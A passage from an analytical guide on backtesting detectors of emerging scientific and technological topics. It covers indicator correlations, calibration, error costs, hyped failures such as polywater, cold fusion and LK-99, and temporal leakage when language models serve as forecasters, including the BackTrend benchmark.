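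They then used rank correlation to check how well each indicator alone predicted later use. A rank correlation is 1 if the indicator puts terms in the same order as their later rise and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For computer science terms in English patents, the best predictors were measures of past momentum. The correlation was 0.50 for the yearly increase in the number of times patents used a term and 0.47 for the term's total use over the previous three years. It was only 0.26 for the average percentage growth rate, probably because percentages swing widely when counts are small. The pattern was similar in Chinese patents, where the correlation was again 0.50 for yearly increase and only 0.06 for percentage growth.

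Most other indicators also seemed to predict later use, but many did so only because they rise with past use. Babko-Malaya and colleagues tested this with partial correlations, which measure what an indicator adds once earlier use of the term is known. The table's middle column gives the highest correlation they found for each indicator.

| Indicator | Alone | After allowing for past use |
|---|---|---|
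| Statements that the technology is useful or in use | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Description of the term as an invention | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Use as a component of something else | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Maturity, judged from phrases such as "we used" | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Average citations of documents about the term | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| Frequency in an "emerging cluster" of patents | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| Inventor's citation record (Hirsch index) | 0.19 | −0.07 |

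Signs of practical use added the most, but their partial correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the remaining variation in rank. The emerging-cluster indicator had a correlation of 0.42 but added nothing once past use was controlled for. A tester who had skipped that control would have kept it as one of the better signals. It may still help in combination with others, since the forecasting models regularly selected citation and inventor indicators.

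The indicators were also better at predicting whether a term's use would rise than how much it would rise. The yearly increase in use correlated at 0.53 with whether a term's use rose. Among terms whose use rose, it correlated at 0.22 with the size of the rise.

#### Reading the accuracy figures

ARBITER's accuracy figures for English patents come from a garbled phrase, "average recall of 0.49 and 0.52", which is probably missing the word "precision" before 0.52. The CSI is the same whichever number is the precision. It is about 34% for English patents and about 36% for Chinese patents.

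Both figures are above the FUSE threshold, yet Murdick and Klavans state that no team fully met the programme's accuracy requirements while it ran. The calculated scores are probably too high. Babko-Malaya and colleagues used tenfold cross-validation, so ARBITER was trained on terms from the same years as the test terms. Their software also appears to have varied the cut-off for success while searching for the best settings. The lift is unknown without the base rates.

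The ten individual forecasts from 2007 have no scores because the paper does not report how use of those terms changed by 2010. Seven of the forecasts were 0.30 or 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The only zero forecast was for "quantum computing", the term that the most inventors described as an invention in 2005–2007. A forecast dominated by past momentum will tend to be low for a term like this, and an analyst who looked only at the final number would miss the contrary evidence from inventors.

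### Does reading the full text help?

Most detectors use only metadata, such as titles, authors, dates and citations. Another FUSE team, led from Columbia University, tested whether the full text of papers gives better forecasts (McKeown, Daume and colleagues, 2016, *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features*). The team used 3.8 million complete articles from Elsevier and 48 million metadata records, many with abstracts. Its system classified each sentence by its purpose, such as stating an aim or giving background. The system also identified the genes, methods and data sets in each paper, and whether citations were favourable.

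The outcome was growth in the number of papers mentioning a term in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*:

growth score = (1 − r ÷ f) × (1 − 1 ÷ f)

Here r and f are the yearly numbers of papers at the forecast date and the outcome date, each averaged with more weight on later years. The score is zero if f is below r or below 1. The last part of the formula lowers the score when counts are small, so a term that doubles from one paper to two scores 0.25, while one that doubles from 100 to 200 scores almost 0.5. From 2003 to 2007, "microRNA" scored 0.905 and "rewiring" scored 0.145.

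McKeown and colleagues made forecasts for 5,923 terms. The table gives the rank correlation between forecast and outcome for 2007.

| Information used | Elsevier articles only | All records |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.193 | 0.340 |
| Text | 0.373 | 0.407 |
| Both | 0.392 | 0.428 |

Text was almost twice as good as metadata when both came from the Elsevier articles, but most of that advantage disappeared when the metadata covered the wider literature. For someone who already has a large database, the more useful comparison is between good metadata alone (0.340) and the same metadata with text added (0.428). McKeown and colleagues conclude that this gain is worth the extra computing. Some of the text in the larger collection came from abstracts, though, so a user might get part of the gain without buying full articles.

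A simple baseline again did well. For 2006, trends in counts of papers, authors, institutions and journals had a correlation of 0.313, compared with 0.317 for trends in the genes, methods and other items mentioned in the text. Whether citations were favourable mattered little, with a correlation of 0.078.

Two weaknesses in the test affect all these figures. McKeown and colleagues trained and tested on different terms over the same years, so the system learned what kinds of terms grew between 2003 and 2007. They also drew their list of terms from papers published up to 2007 and removed the rare ones, reasoning that these never emerged in the period. A user in 2003 would have had to consider those terms too. The comparison between text and metadata is probably still valid, since both had the same advantages, but the correlations may be higher than the system would achieve in live use.

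### The costs of misses and false alarms

CSI weights misses and false alarms equally, which few users would accept. A false alarm may waste an afternoon of an analyst's time, but it may cost millions for an agency that starts a research programme after every flag.

The peak rule and the four-indicator score show how costs can reverse a ranking. Suppose the score had performed as well for 2013 as it did for 2014. Out of 1,177 successes, it would have missed about 560, with about 1,150 false alarms. The peak rule missed only 210 but raised 4,430 false alarms. If both kinds of error cost the same, the score is far better. Once a miss costs more than about nine times as much as a false alarm, the crude rule becomes the better choice, despite its lower CSI:

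(4,430 − 1,150) ÷ (560 − 210) = 9.4

With a probability for each topic, the user can set the cut-off directly. Leaving a topic unflagged has an expected cost of its probability of success times the cost of a miss. Flagging it has an expected cost of its probability of failure times the cost of a false alarm. The user should therefore flag a topic when:

probability of success > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

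If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 10%. A community at its peak in 2013 had an 18% chance of exceptional growth and would qualify, but one that had peaked a year earlier had a chance of about 7% and would not. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the cut-off falls to just under 5%, and both qualify. The tester should ask users roughly how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm before running the backtest, because a ratio chosen afterwards can make almost any detector look best.

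### Calibration

The cut-off works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the topics given a 30% chance succeed. Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, write that a forecast should ideally come with a probability or a confidence interval. They list 161 of 600 large AI clusters as likely to grow exceptionally between May 2020 and May 2023, but a reader cannot tell from that count whether to expect 150 successes or 16.

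The published four-indicator score can also be used to rank communities but not to estimate their chances. Probit regression produces probabilities, but the formula from Klavans and colleagues leaves out the constant needed to calculate them.

Their counts can be used to check the simpler signal. A forecaster could take the 2013 success rates, grouped by years since each community's peak, and use them as probabilities for 2015.

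| Years since peak | Success rate, 2013 | Communities, 2015 | Expected successes | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9% | 4,585 | 822 | 1,050 |
| 1 | 6.7% | 2,155 | 144 | 170 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 1,558 | 25 | 48 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 1,354 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 or more | 0.1% | 13,248 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | | 22,900 | 1,009 | 1,286 |

The forecaster would have ranked the groups well but set the probabilities too low overall, expecting about a fifth fewer successes than occurred. The two years come from different maps, and the 2015 clusters used later citations, so leakage may explain some of the gap. A live forecaster would also have had to use older rates, because the 2013 outcomes were not known until after 2016. The example still shows that a detector can rank topics reliably even when its probabilities are inaccurate.

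Training methods can also distort probabilities. Because growing clusters were rare, ETO repeated them in the training data so that its neural network would not predict "no" every time. Suppose growing clusters then made up half the training examples but only 9% of real clusters. A network calibrated on those examples would give 50% to a cluster whose real chance of growing was 9%, and 90% to one whose real chance was about 47%. The tester can correct this by multiplying the predicted odds by the ratio of the real odds of growth to the odds in the training data. Without this correction, flagging every cluster above 50% would mean flagging every cluster with a real chance above 9%, which would produce many false alarms.

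Testers often score probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. Like precision, the Brier score needs to be compared with a baseline. If 4% of topics succeed, someone who gives every topic a 4% chance gets 0.038, which looks excellent even though the forecasts don't distinguish between topics.

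### Margins of error

Every score also needs an interval. The 95% Wilson interval for precision is about 37% to 49% in computing (111 of 258 flags correct) and about 15% to 25% in civics (46 of 233). These intervals do not overlap, so chance in the individual flags is unlikely to explain the difference between the two fields. Engineering's interval of 28% to 40% includes the 33% benchmark, so its narrow pass is not firm evidence that it meets the standard. For basic physics, with five of 14 flags correct, the interval is 16% to 61%.

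These intervals treat flags as independent, so they are too narrow as a guide to other forecast years.

CSI has no equally simple formula for its interval, because a change in the number of correct flags also changes the number of misses. A tester can instead use the bootstrap, which means drawing topics at random from the full list, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original, and then recalculating the CSI. After a thousand samples, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If related topics tend to rise together, the tester should draw whole groups of them rather than single topics.

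The same procedure can compare a detector with a simple rule. In each sample, the tester scores both methods on the same topics and records the difference. This is more sensitive than checking whether two separate intervals overlap, because a sample with many easy successes tends to raise both scores and so affects their difference less. If the interval for the difference includes zero, the backtest has not shown that the detector is better than the rule.

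## False alarms from hype and fashion

Some false alarms come from small publication counts that rose by chance, and others from topics that attracted many researchers but produced no lasting technology. Careful counting removes many of the first kind, but it can't remove the second, because the growth in papers is real.

Attention can raise a topic's publication count even when the research isn't progressing. Researchers apply for whatever funding is available and describe old work with fashionable terms. They also rush to check startling claims, and a paper reporting that a claim failed adds as much to the count as one confirming it. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues found in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* that models of contagious disease describe the growth of scientific fields well. These models track how quickly people join a field, and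 a mistaken idea can attract them as easily as a sound one.

A steep rise in publications does not by itself indicate hype. *Deeper into innovation forecasting* (2015) cites evidence that most research fields grow in bursts, sometimes a hundredfold in about a year, perhaps because scientists move in from nearby subjects.

### Polywater and cold fusion

In 1962, Soviet scientists reported that water condensed in very thin tubes had unusual properties. Few people noticed until 1969, when an American group confirmed the finding in *Science* under the name "polywater". The properties turned out to come from impurities. Cold fusion began in March 1989, when two chemists at the University of Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Other laboratories could not reliably reproduce their result.

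Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted the publications on both.

| Year | Polywater | Year | Cold fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 1989 | 246 |
| 1963 | 0 | 1990 | 320 |
| 1964 | 2 | 1991 | 177 |
| 1965 | 3 | 1992 | 96 |
| 1966 | 8 | 1993 | 96 |
| 1967 | 18 | 1994 | 65 |
| 1968 | 20 | 1995 | 54 |
| 1969 | 55 | 1996 | 73 |
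| 1970 | 132 | 1997 | 49 |
| 1971 | 129 | 1998 | 53 |
| 1972 | 56 | 1999 | 31 |
| 1973 | 13 | 2000 | 29 |
| 1974 | 5 | 2001 | 20 |

Ackermann did not run a detector on these counts, but anyone can apply the simpler signals to them by cutting the series off at each year. The calculations below assume that the wider literature stayed the same size and that neither topic had earlier papers. Burst detection uses the usual settings, with the cold fusion series starting in 1980, and the Emergence Score is calculated for a field of 10,000 papers a year. Each date is the last year of data used, so a user would have seen the change some months later.

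| Signal | Flags polywater | Drops it | Flags cold fusion | Drops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers doubled in a year, to at least ten | 1967, and again in 1969 | 1968, and again in 1971 | 1989 | 1990 |
| Highest count so far, at least 20 papers | 1968 | 1971 | 1989 | 1991 |
| Burst detection | 1966 | 1972 | 1989 | 1993 |
| Emergence Score | 1968 | 1972 | 1991 | 1992 |

All four signals flag both cold fusion and polywater. The doubling rule flags cold fusion only if the analyst adds a small constant to every count, because growth from zero is undefined. The Emergence Score does worst on cold fusion. Its persistence test requires papers in three different years, so it first flags the topic on data through 1991, with a score of 23.4, after the count had fallen by 45%. A year later, the score is −15.7. Polywater's score peaks at 14.8 on data through 1971, when its growth had stopped.

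A backtest that measures success by publication growth can count early flags on a fad as correct and only the late ones as false alarms. Polywater had 20 papers in 1968 and 129 in 1971, so a flag from 1968 easily passes a test of growth over three years. A flag from 1969 fails because the count in 1972 was almost the same as in 1969. Flags on cold fusion fail the same test from the start because its papers peaked in the second year.

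The dates also depend on the source of the counts. Ackermann used specialist bibliographies, while the Science Citation Index, the main database of the time, covered only about two-thirds of the papers. With counts from the index alone, the rule based on the highest count both flags and drops polywater a year later than it does with the bibliographies.

#### Ackermann's indicators

Ackermann tested six features, suggested in earlier writing, that might distinguish failed epidemics of papers from normal science: a few founding papers, a rush of new authors, several disciplines taking part, a steep rise and fall in publications, a preference for journals that publish quickly, and more authors per paper. The first four were present in both polywater and cold fusion research. Fast journals published most polywater papers in 1969 and 1970, when the topic was growing quickest, but never most cold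 fusion papers. The number of authors per paper showed no clear pattern.

These indicators are little use as a filter. A fall in publications is visible only after it has happened, and Ackermann calls the presence of founding papers almost tautological. He compared failed epidemics with the whole Science Citation Index, so the test shows how they differ from average science but not from successful topics that grew just as fast. High-temperature superconductivity, which he cites as an epidemic that became a lasting field, would probably meet the first three indicators too.

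Removing self-citations would not have helped much with polywater. Ackermann's *Bibliometrics of a controversial scientific literature* found that self-citations had no significant effect on polywater's publication pattern.

### Whether researchers join up

Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, proposed looking at who works with whom. They drew a link between any two authors who had written a paper together and measured how the number of links grew with the number of authors:

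links = A × authors^α

Here A is a constant for each field. If α is above 1, the average author gains collaborators as the field grows. Bettencourt and Kaiser take this as a sign that people share concepts and methods. They estimated α for seven established fields and for cold fusion.

| Field | α | Change in links per author when authors double |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 1.38 | +30% |
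| String theory | 1.36 | +28% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.17 | +13% |
| H5N1 influenza | 1.05 | +4% |
| Cold fusion | 0.99 | −1% |

In each successful field, most authors eventually belonged to one connected network. The cold fusion network stayed in separate pieces, even though the data included 871 papers and 1,637 authors from that field.

Requiring a connected network might have caught cold fusion, but the case for this filter rests on that single failure. The filter could also have rejected important work. Papers on quantum computing go back to 1967, but the field did not become more connected until about 1995, when researchers began to share a common framework. The margin between cold fusion and H5N1 influenza is also narrow, although research on a dangerous virus is not a fad. Bettencourt and Kaiser regard a connected network as probably necessary for a breakthrough but not sufficient.

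The lead time lost depends on how large a field must be before its authors form a connected network. In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015), this transition came at 18 authors for H5N1 influenza, 171 for quantum computing, 1,460 for nanotechnology and 6,285 for sustainability science. The range is so wide that a detector can't classify a disconnected field of 1,000 authors as failed or just slow to connect.

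### LK-99

On 22 July 2023, a Korean team claimed that a material called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and normal pressure. Laboratories responded within days, and *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99* (2023) appeared the same month. In August, *Absence of superconductivity in LK-99 at ambient conditions* (2023) reported no sign of superconductivity at room temperature. By November, *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) had traced the odd measurements to a copper sulphide impurity.

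No yearly count comparable to Ackermann's appears to be available, but Marcus Schwarting found about 160 relevant papers for a chapter of *Reflections from the 2024 Large Language Model (LLM) Hackathon* (2024). Schwarting used a language model to judge whether each abstract supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. Each verdict moved an estimated probability up or down, with more weight for papers in highly cited journals. The probability started at 20%, never passed 30% and fell below 1% by mid-September 2023. A betting market on whether the result would replicate had peaked at about 60%.

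The exercise suggests that the content of papers can expose a false claim while their number is still rising. But it is only one case, and Schwarting chose the settings after the answer was known. The speed also depended on preprints, papers posted before peer review. *On the synthesis methodologies to prepare Pb9Cu(PO4)6O* (2023), a failed replication in a peer-reviewed journal, came out in mid-December. A detector that used complete yearly counts would have first detected LK-99 in early 2024, after most specialists had rejected it.

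Papers on LK-99 were still appearing in 2026. *Glassy magnetic freezing of interacting clusters in LK-99-family materials* (2026) uses the name for a group of chemically different materials and sets aside the question of room-temperature superconductivity. A count of papers that mention "LK-99" therefore no longer measures interest in the original claim.

### Relabelled work

A fashionable word can spread through a literature without much new research. The prefix "nano" is the usual example. Bettencourt and colleagues cite Cyrus Mody's historical study "How probe microscopists became nanotechnologists". Probe microscopes trace a surface with a fine tip, and people were building them before "nanotechnology" became a popular label.

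An invented example shows what relabelling does to a detector that counts terms.

| Papers per year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ultrafine powder" | 195 | 150 | 90 | 40 |
| "Nanopowder" | 5 | 55 | 120 | 175 |
| Total on the subject | 200 | 205 | 210 | 215 |

Use of "nanopowder" grew 35-fold in three years, while research on the subject grew by 7.5%. A detector based on citations would be less likely to raise a false alarm, because the relabelled papers still cite the older ones. The tester can also check whether the researchers who wrote the new papers had already published on ultrafine powders. If most of them had, an existing community has adopted a new word.

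It is hard to say how much of nanotechnology's growth came from relabelling. Bettencourt and Kaiser's 2015 data contain 521,075 nanotechnology publications from 1990 to 2010. The field passes their collaboration test comfortably, with an α of 1.36, although its network is looser than those of smaller fields. A shared label can bring together people who had not worked together before, so relabelling and real change may happen at the same time. A filter that discarded every renamed subject would miss some real change.

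### Paper mills and machine-written papers

Paper mills are businesses that produce fake research papers and sell authorship of them. Paper mills and text-generating software can add papers to a topic without anyone doing the research.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an automated check of 97.1 million references for fabricated citations. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 cited at least one work that does not exist. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes one paper in which 18 of the 30 references appeared to be invented.

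These figures do not measure how many papers are fake, because a careless author can add an invented reference to an honest study and a competent paper mill can cite only real work. Even so, one in 277 is less than 0.4% of papers, too few to distort the total for a large field. Small topics are more vulnerable because a few extra papers can push them past a growth threshold.

Growth in the literature as a whole also inflates a topic's count. *The State of Papers, Retractions, and Preprints* (Saqr, 2025) found that publications registered with Crossref have doubled every 9.8 years since 2004, about 7% growth a year. At that rate, a topic's count can double in a decade without its share of the literature increasing.

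Fake papers can also distort citation clusters. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* describes a network of preprints whose invented authors cited real research. Such citations matter more as journals cite more unvetted preprints, a trend reported in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026). Quality controls can distort publication counts too. Major machine-learning venues have restricted position papers to maintain quality, and a detector could wrongly register the resulting drop as a loss of interest.

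Testers can remove retracted papers from a backtest, but only those that journals had retracted by the forecast date. The Retraction Watch Database lists more than 64,000 retractions, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). Using retractions made after the forecast date is leakage and would make the detector look better at avoiding fraud than it could have been.

### The hype cycle

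The best-known model of technology fashion is the hype cycle, which the research firm Gartner has published every year since 1995. In this model, interest in a new technology rises quickly to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", then slowly recovers as people find practical uses. If most technologies followed this curve, a detector could treat a fall in attention as a stage on the way to success.

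Most technologies do not seem to follow Gartner's hype cycle. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's lists in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016). According to TechRecipe's summary, the lists had included more than 200 technologies, and only a few, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, grew as the charts predicted. Gerard objects that the model is not based on empirical studies and does not allow for technologies that take a different course.

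The Economist's *Free exchange* column extended Mullany's work in 2024. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. If both figures describe the same set of technologies, about half of them entered the trough (20% ÷ 40%). A forecast that every technology in the trough will recover would have a precision of 40%. Gartner also accepts in *Understanding the Hype Cycle* that some technologies never leave the trough.

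These estimates are rough because Gartner's analysts choose which technologies to list and where to place each one on the curve, and because a technology can leave the list after succeeding, failing or changing its name. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) found little experimental confirmation of the curve, and *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) still found few systematic tests of it using data collected as events unfolded. The hype cycle fits some technologies in hindsight, but a detector should not use it to forecast a recovery.

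### Filters against hype and their cost

Filtering out hype requires waiting for evidence that attention alone cannot produce. This shortens the lead time, sometimes so much that the flag is no longer useful.

| Filter | How it handles the known failures | Cost in lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Removes polywater and cold fusion, but only after their papers collapse | 3–4 years in these cases |
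| Independent groups | Lets both through | Short |
| Connected network | Would probably have removed cold fusion | Until the field has anywhere from tens to thousands of authors |
| Replication | Removed LK-99, but let polywater through in 1969 | Weeks to years |
| Measured performance | Works only if outsiders run a standard test | Usually years |
| Use as a component | Would probably remove all three | Usually the longest |

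Testing for persistence by requiring a minimum number of papers each year is too weak, since cold fusion had at least 20 a year for 13 years in a row. A better rule delays each new flag and issues it only if, after the wait, the topic still has at least half as many papers a year as at its peak. Applied to the flags based on the highest count so far, this rule needs a wait of three years to remove cold fusion and four to remove polywater. Forecasts of publication growth work best three to four years ahead, so the wait would use up nearly all the warning time.

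Counting independent research groups helps prevent false alarms caused by a single prolific laboratory, but a startling claim can still cause one because many teams will try to check it. The pattern of collaboration between the teams may be more informative, but the evidence for this includes only one failed field.

Independent replication is better evidence for a finding than the number of people working on it, and it comes quickly when a material is cheap to make. An early replication can still be wrong. The 1969 American paper that started the rush into polywater was a replication by a separate group, published in a leading journal. A stricter filter would require several replications that checked for impurities, so somebody would have to read the papers.

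One filter for false alarms is measured performance, such as a solar cell's efficiency under a standard light, recorded year by year. The first reported numbers are not enough. The evidence for LK-99 as a superconductor included a video of a sample partly floating over a magnet and a sharp drop in resistance. Both observations were real, but they had an explanation other than superconductivity. The filter also excludes basic discoveries that have no agreed measure of performance yet.

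**Use as a component.** Once engineers build a technology into something else, it has usually begun to work. The patent system ARBITER found that signs of practical use still helped to predict later use after allowing for past popularity, though only modestly. Patents alone are weaker evidence of use, because an inventor can patent a hope. PatSnap's *Room-temperature superconductor research 2026 landscape* (2026) reports that patent activity in that field has risen by 70% since 2021, although no material meets all five of its criteria for a breakthrough. (PatSnap sells software for searching patents.)

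A detector can flag a topic at once, mark the flag as unconfirmed, and confirm or withdraw it as evidence arrives. An analyst can then read about the topic early without anyone committing money to it. The tester should score confirmed and unconfirmed flags separately, since the unconfirmed ones will have more lead time and lower precision.

### Whether hype can make a technology succeed

Some hype may be partly self-fulfilling. OODA Loop's *Was Artificial generative intelligence just a hype and is it losing steam?* sets out the argument that money spent during a boom builds infrastructure that later makes wide adoption possible. If so, attention is a legitimate signal, and a detector that filters it out will miss technologies that succeed partly because people were excited about them.

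Funding cannot make a false claim true. A laboratory sponsored by Toyota spent more than £12 million on cold fusion and closed in 1998 without results, according to Skepticblog (2012). Funding can more plausibly help technologies that already work but are expensive or unreliable. Speech recognition was on Gartner's first chart in 1995 and took decades longer to mature than Gartner expected. Flagging it in 1995 would count as a false alarm over a five-year horizon but as correct over 25 years.

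The Economist's figures show that many technologies fail after a boom, but not how many of the survivors would have failed without one. A tester could compare topics that looked alike in the scientific record but received very different amounts of press coverage or funding. If the topics that received more succeed more often, attention has some predictive value, though investors may simply have recognised the better prospects. Until someone makes that comparison, reporting results with and without the filter is safer than assuming that hype is only noise.

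### Putting hyped failures into a test set

A test set should include hyped failures, and not just the well-known ones. Polywater and cold fusion can help show how a detector behaves, but they are too few and too famous to show how often it will raise a false alarm.

1. **Select by a rule that ignores the outcome.** For example, take every topic whose papers at least doubled within a year to reach 50 or more. Polywater qualifies in 1969 and cold fusion in 1989, and the same rule will bring in fast-growing successes. If there are too many to follow, draw a random sample, or use matched controls.
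2. **Add lists made at the time.** Gartner's old charts name technologies that were fashionable in a given year. The tester should follow every entry, including half-forgotten ones. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) discusses two candidates, which it describes as a possible forgotten wave of AI. The topic definition has to settle in advance whether a later revival under a similar name counts as success.
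3. **Use the names of the time.** The Soviet papers of 1962 did not say "polywater", and later work on cold fusion often uses "low energy nuclear reactions", so a search for the famous names alone misses both.
4. **Test several forecast dates.** A flag for polywater has a different meaning in 1966, 1969 and 1971. The tester should record when the detector first flags each failure and how long it takes to drop it.
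5. **Record two outcomes.** Scoring each flag on both publication growth and practical use shows which flags merely anticipated a fad.
6. **Report the hyped group separately.** Adding extra failures to the full candidate list would change the base rate and make precision meaningless.

Overall precision can hide a detector's tendency to flag hyped topics that later fail. In the invented test of 10,000 topics, the detector raised 100 false alarms. Suppose 30 of the topics were hyped failures and the detector flagged 27 of them. Hyped failures would then make up 0.3% of the candidates but 27% of the false alarms. They are also the false alarms most likely to cost money, because an analyst who looks up a hyped topic will find plenty of enthusiastic papers that seem to confirm the flag.

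## Backtesting language models as detectors

A large language model can work as a detector without counting or clustering. An analyst gives it recent abstracts, or just the name of a field, and asks which topics will grow. Backtesting such a detector is difficult because the model's training text usually runs past the forecast date. For example, a model trained on text up to 2025 can name deep learning from memory when asked which computing topics of 2014 will take off. Removing later papers from the database does not help, because the model has already been trained on later text.

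### How memory inflates a score

Information about later events can leak into a model's forecasts even if the model never saw the test question or its answer. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) traces this leak to text written between the forecast date and the training cutoff, the date at which the model's training text ends. Such text reflects how events turned out. A model can learn that a technique succeeded from a 2022 review that treats it as standard, even if the review never mentions growth.

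Zhang and Stadie describe partial memory as a pull towards the truth:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Suppose a language model's forecast is a weighted average of the outcome it remembers and the forecast it would make without that memory. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the memory has weight w, from 0 to 1. The memory then reduces the squared error by a share of w × (2 − w). For example, if the model would give a topic a 20% chance of growing without the memory, and the topic grows, the squared error is 0.64. With w at 0.5, the forecast rises to 60% and the error falls to 0.16, a reduction of three-quarters. The absolute reduction is largest where the forecast without memory is furthest from the truth, as with the obscure topics that grew unexpectedly, which a detector is supposed to find.

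Zhang and Stadie tested how much a language model's forecasts improve when its training text contains the outcomes. They trained two copies of one model on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words), except that news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes in only one copy's training text. One such document per question lowered the average squared error by about 0.01. With 64 documents per question, the error fell by 0.063 overall, by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions, and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The questions came from prediction markets and similar forecasting sites, so the size of the effect may differ for research topics.

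### Leaks through embeddings and labels

Older methods have the same leak when one of their steps uses a recent language model. BERTopic, for instance, groups documents by their embeddings. *NoLBERT* (2025) gives the example of "running a program", which meant organising an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by the end of the century. Embeddings from a model trained on both periods mix the two meanings. In a backtest, they may also place two lines of research close together because later papers connected them, much as later citations do when papers are clustered.

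Labels can also bring later knowledge into a backtest, though less obviously. If a recent language model picks the two main topics out of each 2010 abstract, it may favour phrases that later became familiar. A detector that counts those labels would then be using later knowledge, even if the detector itself contains no language model.

For embeddings, the tester can train a new model on text from before each forecast date, as Tshitoyan and colleagues did for materials science. *NoLBERT* takes a similar approach to general text, using a model trained only on documents from 1976 to 1995. For labels, extracting phrases by fixed rules is safer than using a recent model.

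### BackTrend

*BackTrend* tests whether language models can find the early research directions behind topics that later matured. It starts from 25 AI and machine learning topics identified in a 2024 report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, such as large language models and machine unlearning. For each topic, it collects papers from 2019 to 2024 and uses a language model to extract up to two candidate directions from each abstract published by 2023. It then merges candidates with similar meanings.

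A candidate could be a research problem or a method. To count as a weak signal, it had to pass four tests based on its frequency, meaning its yearly share of the topic's papers, excluding surveys.

1. From some starting year between 2019 and 2022, its frequency follows a rising exponential curve from a low base.
2. Its frequency in 2024 is at least 1.2 times its highest frequency in 2019–2023.
3. The rise lasts until 2023. A problem's frequency that year must be at least 80% of its highest since the starting year. A method's frequency must never fall below 80% of the previous year's, ignoring years with at most one paper.
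4. Before the starting year, its frequency was never higher than in the starting year itself or than 60% of the 2023 figure, whichever is larger.

A candidate that rose from 0.1% of papers in 2019 to 1% in 2023 would need at least 1.2% in 2024. This second test is probably easier to pass than the threshold suggests, because the measure changes. Up to 2023, a paper counts if its abstract is about the candidate, but in 2024 it counts if it cites any of the candidate's earlier papers, even in passing. The developers chose citations because researchers often rename a subject as it matures.

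Of the candidates, 125 passed the tests. Two of the developers checked each one and kept 66 (34 problems and 32 methods), which belong to 18 of the 25 topics.

The systems received the name of a mature topic and had to list at least ten early problems or methods, using only evidence up to the end of 2023. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each answer meant the same thing as a weak signal on the reference list. Coverage is the share of signals on that list that match one of a system's first ten answers.

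| System | Source of evidence | F1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Memory only | 10.1% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Memory only | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Memory only | 5.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50 retrieved papers | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 retrieved papers | 4.4% | 12.7% |
| DR-Tulu-8B | Repeated searches | 6.0% | 14.4% |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B | Repeated searches | 5.6% | 10.4% |

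Human judges gave similar scores, and DeepSeek-R1 again ranked first, at 9.0%. Every system did better on problems than on methods. Wrong answers were typically about a neighbouring subject, or much broader or narrower than the listed signal.

#### What the scores mean

The F1 scores are better than they look because the benchmark's lists of signals are short. Of the 30 lists, 16 contain only one signal. A system that gives ten answers and finds that signal has a recall of 100% but a precision of 10%, so its F1 is 18%. A system that found every signal with ten answers per list would average an F1 of about 33% over all 30 lists. Coverage is not limited in this way, so the 18.5% is more informative, though it is imprecise. On 66 signals, a recall of 18% has a Wilson interval of about 11% to 29%, so many of the differences between systems may be due to chance.

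The reference list is incomplete as well. Two annotators who had not seen the list judged 100 answers that matched nothing on it. One found 57% of them to be plausible weak signals, and the other found 49%. So many of the answers counted as errors may be sound. But "plausible" is a looser standard than the four frequency tests, and annotators who know how AI developed will find many early directions plausible.

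A larger limitation is that the tester tells the system which topic matured. The system only has to reconstruct the route to a known success, and never has to pick that success from among topics that failed. *BackTrend* contains no negative cases, and it excludes the seven topics without signals from scoring, so a system is not penalized for inventing precursors for them. A high score would be evidence that a system knows a field's history well, but not that it can flag emerging technologies.

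The remaining problem is that the models may know about work published after the 2023 cutoff. For the three systems that work from memory, the cutoff is only an instruction in the prompt. The other four can retrieve only papers from before 2024, but the models that read those papers may have been trained on later text. Tongyi-DeepResearch scored an F1 of 4.9% with no searches, 7.9% with up to eight rounds and 5.6% with no limit, which suggests that most of its score was available from memory. The design does not separate what a model could have learned by 2023 from what it learned afterwards.

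The developers argue that leakage would raise the scores, so their main finding, that all the systems do badly, still holds. This is a fair argument, but leakage could still affect the ranking. DeepSeek-R1 may lead because it learned more about the events of 2024 during training.

### CUSP

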